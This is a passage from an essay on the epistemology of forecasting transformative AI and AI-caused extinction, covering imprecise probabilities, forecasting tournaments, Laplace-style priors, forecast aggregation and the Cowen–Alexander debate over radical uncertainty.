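If a set of probabilities includes every value from 0 to 1, evidence may never narrow it. Starting probabilities of 0 and 1 stay fixed whatever the evidence, and those in between move but still fill the whole range. The statistician Peter Walley replied that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which nobody should expect much, and that a slightly narrower range responds well to evidence, as the visitor's does. An answer of "I don't know" about transformative AI therefore has to rule out some probabilities if evidence is ever to improve it.

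Learning something can also widen a set of probabilities. In a puzzle by Roger White, someone takes a statement about which you know nothing, writes "true" or "false" on the heads side of a fair coin, whichever is correct, and writes the other word on the tails side. You can't see which side is heads. Your credence in heads is 50% before the toss, and the coin lands with "true" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in the statement, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Seeing the coin land seems to have replaced a well-founded probability with an unknown one. Defenders of using sets answer that this is strange but not irrational. People with different precise credences in the statement would all start at 50% for heads, and after the toss each would move to their own credence in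 the statement.

Elga's objection uses two bets on an untested coin, offered one after the other. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse, so anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. Yet a person whose probability for heads runs from 0 to 1 can value each bet at anything from minus $10 to $15, and may turn both down. Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise. Others then found decision rules for sets of probabilities that forbid refusing both bets, as Elga acknowledged in a correction. Those rules lead to odd choices in other cases. The objection now bears more on which rule to use than on whether people can lack a precise credence.

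Risk managers have to work with contested figures whichever side is right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings of an AI catastrophe with those of the engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on and had to derive probabilities from expert judgement, as is common in risk assessment. On this view, AI differs from more familiar hazards only in degree, which seems right for most practical purposes. Knight's "risk" and "uncertainty" are the two ends of a scale on which evidence fixes a probability less and less firmly, from fire statistics to the gardener's ten seeds to the stranger's bag.

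Ignorance does not justify a low probability on either view. A Bayesian who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls bets on red at even odds. Someone who represents the same ignorance with a set of probabilities keeps the high values along with the low ones. The two views differ when an action is worth taking at some of those values but not at others. The Bayesian averages the values and acts on the result, while the defender of sets needs a further rule for choosing.

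## Can the probability be estimated well enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), two computer scientists at Princeton argue that governments should not base policy on published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind if companies or academics use such estimates. But they think these estimates are too poorly grounded to justify government decisions, especially when someone multiplies them by enormous stakes. Parts of their argument fail when applied to whether transformative AI will arrive by 2100.

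### Frequencies, theories and guesses

A government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to defend a probability to someone who doubts it: counting how often similar events have happened, deriving the figure from a theory, or asking others to trust the forecaster's judgement.

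Estimating a probability by counting requires a reference class, a group of past cases in which to measure how often the event happened. Car insurers use the accident records of similar drivers, and different definitions of "similar" might change the estimated risk by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

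Even a large dataset may not include events as extreme as the one being estimated. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, discusses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the frequency of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to a death toll of everyone alive gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extension covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

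Asteroids are the exception because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, since the process is purely physical. Physicists also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

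The remaining option is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also say that guesswork is involved in Nick Bostrom's advice that forecasters should allow for the chance that their own assessment of a risk is wrong. A forecaster who follows that advice has to guess both the probability that their model is wrong and the risk if it is, because the model can't supply either number. Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments requires the same two guesses.

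### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts in relevant fields. They debated in stages, and the organisers rewarded them for both accuracy and persuading others. Because nobody could wait until 2100 to score the long-range answers, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

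| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper-quartile estimate is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate, but this compares the more worried side of one group with the less worried side of the other. The medians differ by a factor of eight, which is still a lot for people who had spent months reading each other's arguments. The organisers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, also reports a gap on extinction from any cause by 2100, which the median expert put at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

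Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that forecasters who disagreed did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The organisers later brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broad differences in outlook that had little to do with AI.

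The way a question is asked can affect the estimate more than who answers it. titotal describes a companion survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a huge margin. Asking for a percentage may lead people to give numbers above 1%, and the lightning example may lead them to give tiny ones.

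Expert estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), according to figures cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025). Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited, and found that their opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that might resist control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that better explanations would help, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show that reading changed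 their minds.

### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster?

When forecasters can't explain their numbers, we can still judge their election forecasts by their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events. They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

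Under the logarithmic score, forecasters earn the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under the Brier score, they lose the square of the gap between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the difference is tiny. Averaged over all questions, F's expected lead is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck makes each score vary by much more, with a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N). For F's lead to stand out from this noise, N has to be of the order of:

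1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ questions with the logarithmic score

1/ε⁶ = 10¹² questions with the Brier score

These figures of a hundred million and a trillion depend on an assumption that makes the task harder than it needs to be, which is that F and G answer different questions. In a tournament they would answer the same ones, and on 99 questions out of 100 their scores would be identical, so the luck would cancel. F's average lead under the logarithmic score works out at ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F finishes ahead:

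N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score needs about the same number. That is a thousand times fewer than the smaller of the original figures, and a tournament consisting only of events with true chances below 1% would need only about 1,100 questions. But after three years, the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score only 38 questions. Nobody has a thousand settled questions about rare events that resemble human extinction, so the conclusion still holds with the corrected figures. The tournament's designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

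Scoring rules penalize the opposite mistake severely. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Someone whose private estimate covers a wide range therefore has a reason to report a figure towards its upper end. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the forecasting community overlaps with people already worried about extinction. They admit that forecasters could also have reasons to go too low, but set those aside because they think the people proposing restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for politics, but anyone who wants the best estimate has to look for errors in both directions.

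### What numbers are good for anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's own statement that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. No frequency or accepted theory supports that statement either.

Contradictions are also easier to notice in numbers than in words. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. They also say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. These estimates can't all be right, because 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate of extinction. The same person could have said "negligible",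 "unlikely" and "I'd be much more worried" without anyone noticing a problem.

A forecast can be informative even if its exact value is hard to defend, because people can watch it change. No obvious reference class settled whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, but Metaculus users still learned from the news. They gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that no invasion would come. Russia invaded on 24 February.

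Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the example, since they agree that forecasters have shown skill in geopolitics. But they doubt that we could learn much about extinction from anything in the news. Evidence about AI's abilities, by contrast, arrives every month.

### From extinction to arrival

Narayanan and Kapoor are happier with forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a relevant track record, but they object to how the milestones are defined. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They said that if they believed the same figure for real AGI, they would want a safe transition to be a global priority.

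Transformative AI is a bigger event than passing exams, and the lack of a good reference class still makes it harder to forecast. The theories are only slightly better developed than those about extinction. Sarma and colleagues describe models that compare the computing power available for AI with that of the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can move the forecast by decades. The best-known of these models, which Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020, put the median date around 2050. Later analyses using newer trends in the same family of models put it at about 2030. A 20-year shift is serious for anyone who needs a date, but both dates fall well within this century.

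Disagreement is also smaller when the deadline is far away. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2030, and experts gave 9%. The survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which implies a probability somewhat below a half by 2100. Karnofsky's figure for 2100 was about two thirds. Even someone certain of arrival by 2100 would give a probability only about twice that of the typical respondent to that survey question. Extinction forecasts differ by much more than a factor of two.

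The argument about rare events hardly applies here, because few forecasts of arrival by 2100 are below 1%. When probabilities are moderate, track records can quickly show which forecaster is better. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 30%. The better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead after about 15 questions. Arrival will happen at most once, so the 15 questions have to be about something else, such as what AI will be able to do next year. It is uncertain how far skill at those questions carries over to forecasting arrival, but they are much more closely related to arrival than elections are to extinction.

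Selection bias remains a problem, but it doesn't skew every group's estimates in the same direction. In Field's survey of people who work on AI, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it.

### An estimate from almost no information

One way to avoid relying on anyone's intuition is to ask what a person should believe who knows only that people have been trying to build AGI for some time and haven't succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1) in the notation of the seed example. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m tries is:

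m / (n + m + 1)

AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt, n is 70, and 74 years remain through the end of 2100. The chance of failing next year is 71/72, the chance of failing again the year after is 72/73, and so on. Multiplying all 74 fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving 71/145. The chance of success by the end of 2100 is therefore 74/145, or about 51%.

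An estimate based on past failures depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and when the attempts began. Counting in months instead of years changes almost nothing, because it multiplies the past and future attempts by the same number. But the start date matters a lot. If serious attempts began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom, there have been only 14 yearly failures. Starting the count in 1822, when Charles Babbage was trying to build a calculating machine, gives more than 200.

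Years may also be the wrong unit for counting attempts, since many more people work on AI now than in 1956. If an attempt is instead the amount of research done in an average past year, and every future year brings ten times that amount, there are 70 past attempts and 740 future ones, and the probability rises to 91%. If progress depends on doubling all the research done so far, and researchers have managed 15 doublings with 5 to come, the probability falls to 24%. These research figures are invented, but the same rule produces both probabilities.

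Tom Davidson explored this approach in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson rejected Laplace's starting point because it implies absurd confidence at the beginning. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, within ten years. Nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI by 1966. Davidson instead asked how likely success in the first year should have seemed, given how often people achieve other ambitious research goals, and preferred figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as the central choice. If the first-year chance is 1 in k, the formula becomes:

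m / (k + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. The table applies both versions to the years up to 2100.

| What counts as an attempt | First-attempt chance | Calculation | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year since 1956 | 1 in 2 | 74/145 | 51% |
| Each month since 1956 | 1 in 2 | 888/1,729 | 51% |
| Each year since 1822 | 1 in 2 | 74/279 | 27% |
| Each year since 2012 | 1 in 2 | 74/89 | 83% |
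| A fixed amount of research | 1 in 2 | 740/811 | 91% |
| Each doubling of total research | 1 in 2 | 5/21 | 24% |
| Each year since 1956 | 1 in 100 | 74/243 | 30% |
| Each year since 1956 | 1 in 300 | 74/443 | 17% |
| Each year since 1956 | 1 in 1,000 | 74/1,143 | 6% |

Davidson also tried versions that counted researchers and computing power, and arrived at probabilities of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These were meant as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at AI's progress. The calculations treat 2026 the same way as 1960, as another year without success, so anyone who wants a forecast still has to add what people have learned about AI.

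Starting points like these can be badly wrong for events that we have no particular reason to expect. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to give less than a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's modesty leads him to overestimate the risk by a factor of about 700. Laplace's rule has a similar flaw, since it gives the same 51% to any feat that people have attempted every year since 1956 without success, however hard it is. There is more reason to expect AGI than an arbitrary feat, because many capable people are working on it and making progress, but the rule doesn't use that evidence.

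The calculation is more useful for testing someone else's confidence. With yearly attempts since 1956, a probability below one in a thousand by 2100 requires k to be at least about 74,000. So a person who starts this way and calls the chance of AGI this century negligible must either have thought the chance of success in the first year was below about 1 in 74,000, or have found strong evidence against AGI since then.

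### Combining estimates that disagree

If one adviser says 0.1% and another says 50%, the obvious compromise is the average, which is about 25%. But it's also possible to average the odds, and that gives a very different answer. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 0.1% is odds of about 0.001 and 50% is odds of 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

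√(0.001001 × 1) ≈ 0.0316

0.0316 / 1.0316 ≈ 3.1%

The same two opinions can thus support a figure of 25% or 3%. Each method suits a different view of why the advisers disagree. If one of them has the right model of the world, and each is equally likely to be right, the plain average follows from the laws of probability. The correction for flawed arguments uses the same kind of average. If both advisers are weighing the same mass of evidence and each could err in either direction, averaging the odds is more natural, because it treats overstating the odds tenfold and understating them tenfold as equally large mistakes.

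The two methods also respond differently to extreme opinions. If the sceptic lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the plain average hardly changes, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.1% to 0.1%. One person with an extreme estimate can therefore move the geometric mean to almost any value. The plain average has the opposite weakness, since it can never fall below half of the most alarmed adviser's estimate, however low the sceptic's is.

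The plain average also depends on whether it is taken before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a discovery multiplies everyone's odds by four. The advisers move from 0.1% and 50% to about 0.4% and 80%, which average to 40%. But averaging them before the discovery gives 25%, and multiplying those odds by four gives 57%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 11% in either order. The plain average also becomes consistent if the adviser who better predicted the discovery gets more weight afterwards, but this requires keeping a record of both opinions after averaging them.

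The method used to combine forecasts matters much more for extinction than for arrival. If two forecasts put the probability of arrival by 2100 at 30% and 90%, their plain average is 60% and the geometric mean of their odds gives 66%. Few decisions depend on that difference. But readers can't interpret a published figure for extinction that combines several people's estimates unless they know which method was used. Neither method helps if the forecasters share a bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do.

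### How past forecasts have turned out

Early forecasts have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would match people and, according to Sarma and colleagues, concluded that the experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Many forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were writing, so their dates contain very little information about the technology. Recent forecasts have broken that pattern, since the expected wait has shrunk much faster than the passage of time would explain, but this alone doesn't show that they are right.

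Forecasts of what AI will do over the next year or two are easier to check, and several groups have now done so.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did, in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
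| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September | Todd |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Around 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 | Todd |
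| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $4.50 per kg (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 | Forecasting Research Institute |

On the four tests of AI that the Forecasting Research Institute scored, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. These forecasters don't underestimate technology in general, because they overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024.

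Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But as individuals they failed to beat the very simple methods of assuming that nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Those methods did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy substantially but still didn't beat extending the trend.

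The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, and found none, so we can't use the record to decide whose extinction estimate to trust. That finding is less relevant to when transformative AI might arrive, because forecasters were most wrong about the speed of AI progress, which directly affects the timing.

Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought wildly aggressive. Todd was among the more optimistic panellists but still badly underestimated progress in mathematics,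 giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class by the end of 2027.

Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Forecasts can evidently depend as much on who is asked as on how far ahead they look. In the table, Epoch's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of a different panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026.

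Most forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Their errors have been about what AI can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. Repeated surprises on mathematics tests are a good reason to move some probability towards earlier dates. That reason is weaker because nobody has a record of predicting how quickly new abilities lead to changes on the scale of the industrial revolution.

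### Which signals are steady enough to rely on

The tests are imperfect measures. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies tune their models for popular benchmarks, and that benchmark questions leak into the training data. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time on a widely used exam, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's score. A forecaster can therefore predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

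A report for RAND ranks the common signals about AI timelines by how robust they are. Language models drafted the report, and its human authors checked it.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more ability |
| Investment by technology companies | High | Investors can be caught in a bubble |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and the forecasters may share biases |
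| Steady gains from larger models | Medium | The pattern may break with new methods |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Economists disagree about how fast AI will spread |

"Robust" here means that a signal is consistent and independent, not that it has predicted AGI accurately. Even by that definition, two of the high ratings look generous. As the report acknowledges, the companies with the largest investments often make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they say. Forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts, so they may all revise their estimates for the same bad reason.

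Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became a target for the industry, and Moore described it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A widely believed forecast of early AGI may attract money and talent that bring the date forward, or alarm governments enough that they delay it.

Sarma and colleagues also take seriously the objection that "When will AGI arrive?" has no clear answer, because AI might exceed people at 80% of tasks and still be either very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% requires. They advise treating any specific year as tentative. The low rating for specific dates matters less for the question of this century, because the deadline is so far beyond most of the dates in dispute. Estimates of 40% and 90% are both defensible, and no available method would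 settle which is right. An estimate of 0.1% or 99.9% would need much better evidence than anyone has produced. The remaining range is wide, but it is narrow enough for any decision that would be the same at 40% and at 90%.

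## Is an unknown probability a reason to set the possibility aside?

Some people conclude that because nobody can estimate the danger from AI, they need not worry about it. The best-known version of this argument, published by the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2023, started a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander. Cowen's argument is about catastrophe. He assumed that AI would transform the world, but denied that anyone could foresee what would follow. Others have reasoned similarly about whether transformative AI will arrive, and that version of the argument has to be judged separately.

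### Cowen's case for going ahead

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen begins by noting that during the lives of almost all Americans, their country has dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and they have seen no truly radical technological change. He thinks AI will bring such change and that hardly anyone is ready for it.

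Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. People can imperfectly predict a radical technology's short-term effects, but not its effects over decades. The press helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Cowen says that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He says the same of fire, although it's easy to imagine alarming objections to it.

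Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He is wary of people who argue themselves into expecting disaster. Destroying is easier than creating, he argues, so someone imagining the future from a blank slate can easily describe how everything might end but struggles to describe how a complicated society would adapt. He thinks that the longer such people argue, the more pessimistic they become and the more they suffer from an "illusion of predictability". He appeals to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that societies develop through countless local decisions that no planner could foresee. He also mocks nine-part arguments built on eight concepts that first appeared on the forum LessWrong eleven years earlier.

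Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane while radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway, he sees no prospect of international cooperation, and a pause might hand the lead to China. He also argues that AI offers immense benefits, including help with other threats to human survival, and concludes that "we should take the plunge". He still supports work on aligning AI with its makers' goals, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

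He has a point about long arguments. If an argument has nine steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are right is:

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

If an argument has nine steps and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all nine hold is about 39%. At 70% per step it is 4%, and at 50% it is 0.2%. Neither 39% nor 4% is negligible, and the conclusion can be true even if the argument fails, as the earlier formula for flawed arguments allows. The same arithmetic applies to a long chain of reasons for expecting things to go well.

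Cowen's optimism is also harder to defend if he is right about prediction. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is a forecast about the long-run effects of a radical technology. The record of past inventions would be flawed evidence for that forecast, because if an invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the safety argument for the particle collider.

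### Alexander's charge

Alexander replied the same month in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander says that people had reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, until AI progressed faster than most of them expected. He points out that when nobody knows when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he thought survival more likely than not, but he said the argument would still be bad if AI never did any harm.

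Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is coming anyway. In his view, several institutions already had the technology, and it was cheap to run, popular with consumers and useful to businesses and armies. He did not believe regulators would ban it. He said Alexander had also left out China, Hayek, Knightian uncertainty, and the possibility that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more of it.

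Alexander's summary does leave out the premise that Cowen's argument mostly depends on, which is that we can't stop AI. It isn't fallacious to conclude from this that we should try to gain something from AI, although the premise may be false. The reasoning doesn't depend on how likely disaster is, because if AI can't be stopped, that is true whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 90%.

But Cowen also makes a claim about probability when he calls extinction a "distant possibility", on a par with every other future one might imagine, and says it should not impress us very much. Knightian uncertainty doesn't support that claim, because an unknown probability could be high as well as low. Alexander's charge is therefore correct for this part of Cowen's argument.

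In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote about alignment at the time, questioned whether stopping and going ahead were the only choices. He compared the debate to the early covid pandemic, when one camp wanted to lock down forever and another wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the better policy was to produce vaccines as fast as possible, with masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime, and he wanted a similar crash programme for alignment. Someone can support such a programme and still agree with Cowen that nobody will halt AI.

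### From "unknown" to "unlikely"

Alexander had trouble working out why uncertainty would make extinction unlikely, so he considered three possible reasons. One is that the base rate is low. Hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so perhaps we should assume AI won't unless we have strong evidence that it will. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. We wouldn't know what it was going to do, but nobody would call it harmless on the grounds that no starship has ever killed us.

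We could try to construct a base rate. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second count is loose, because some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones. Even so, people have to argue for their choice of reference class, as they do when forecasting extinction.

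The starship is a good analogy for whether transformative AI would cause a catastrophe once it arrived, but not for whether it will arrive. In Alexander's story, the astronomers have already seen the ship, and the only question is what it will do. If they had seen nothing, it would be reasonable to assign a very low probability to a starship arriving this century. Someone who doubts that transformative AI is coming can therefore agree with Alexander about the ship, but they then have to argue that progress in AI isn't comparable evidence that it is coming. Cowen couldn't argue this, because he already expected AI to transform the world.

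Another way to reach a low figure is to count scenarios, but Alexander objects that they aren't equally specific or equally likely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium. They might want to settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. If someone lists 100 possibilities and humanity dies in only one, counting gives a 1% chance of extinction, and adding another 100 in which humanity survives would halve it. But "the aliens want to study us" includes far more possibilities than a story in which their religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years.

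Cowen is right that each detailed scenario is unlikely, but extinction is an outcome that many different scenarios could share. If there were 100 equally likely scenarios and 20 of them ended in extinction, each would have a probability of 1% and extinction would have a probability of 20%. The same is true of dates. Suppose transformative AI had only a 1% chance of arriving in any given year, provided that it had not arrived already. The chance that it arrived at some point in the next 74 years would be:

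1 − 0.99⁷⁴ ≈ 52%

Alexander also says that when proof is lacking on both sides, people have to make a best guess rather than treat an unproven claim as having a probability of zero. When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, he recalls, doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied whether it spread between people, and announced that there was no evidence that it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. For a drug that nobody has tested against cancer, the best guess should be low, because most substances don't cure cancer.

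In ordinary speech, "not proven" can easily be mistaken for "improbable." Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, a post on a Stanford blog, quotes Cowen as having "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. Alexander, who put the probability at 33%, wasn't convinced either. The phrase "distant possibility" is just as vague. Alexander asks whether it means 33%, the 5% to 10% that he attributes to the typical AI researcher, or 1%. Even 5% is a serious risk, since few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Alexander suspects that the phrase lets Cowen avoid dismissing the danger outright while still telling people not to worry.

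Cowen has since been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use, according to Yglesias (2026) in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. Yglesias answers that such people mostly gave him optimistic advice, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off. This is some evidence that they were right about how important AI would become, but very little evidence about their forecasts of extinction, because no investor would survive to profit from a correct one.

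### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander proposes that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure has to present a specific case for it. Keynes called this kind of reasoning the principle of indifference, which holds that alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to favour one over another. He immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions.

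The philosopher of science John Norton sets out the simplest one in *Problems for Probability*, using Keynes's example of a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no reason to think the cover is red rather than not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a probability of 1/2. The three add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive colours can't add up to more than 1.

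The same problem applies to the arrival of transformative AI. The table shows what the principle implies for someone who knows nothing about AI, depending on how they divide up the possibilities.

| Possibilities | Chance of arrival this century |
|---|---|
| This century; not this century | 1/2 = 50% |
| This century; later; never | 1/3 = 33% |
| This century; next century; later; never | 1/4 = 25% |
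| Each of the eight decades left in this century, counting the present one; later; never | 8/10 = 80% |

The person knows the same amount in every row. Alexander objected to people who count scenarios as if they were equally likely, but he gets his 50% by doing the same with two scenarios.

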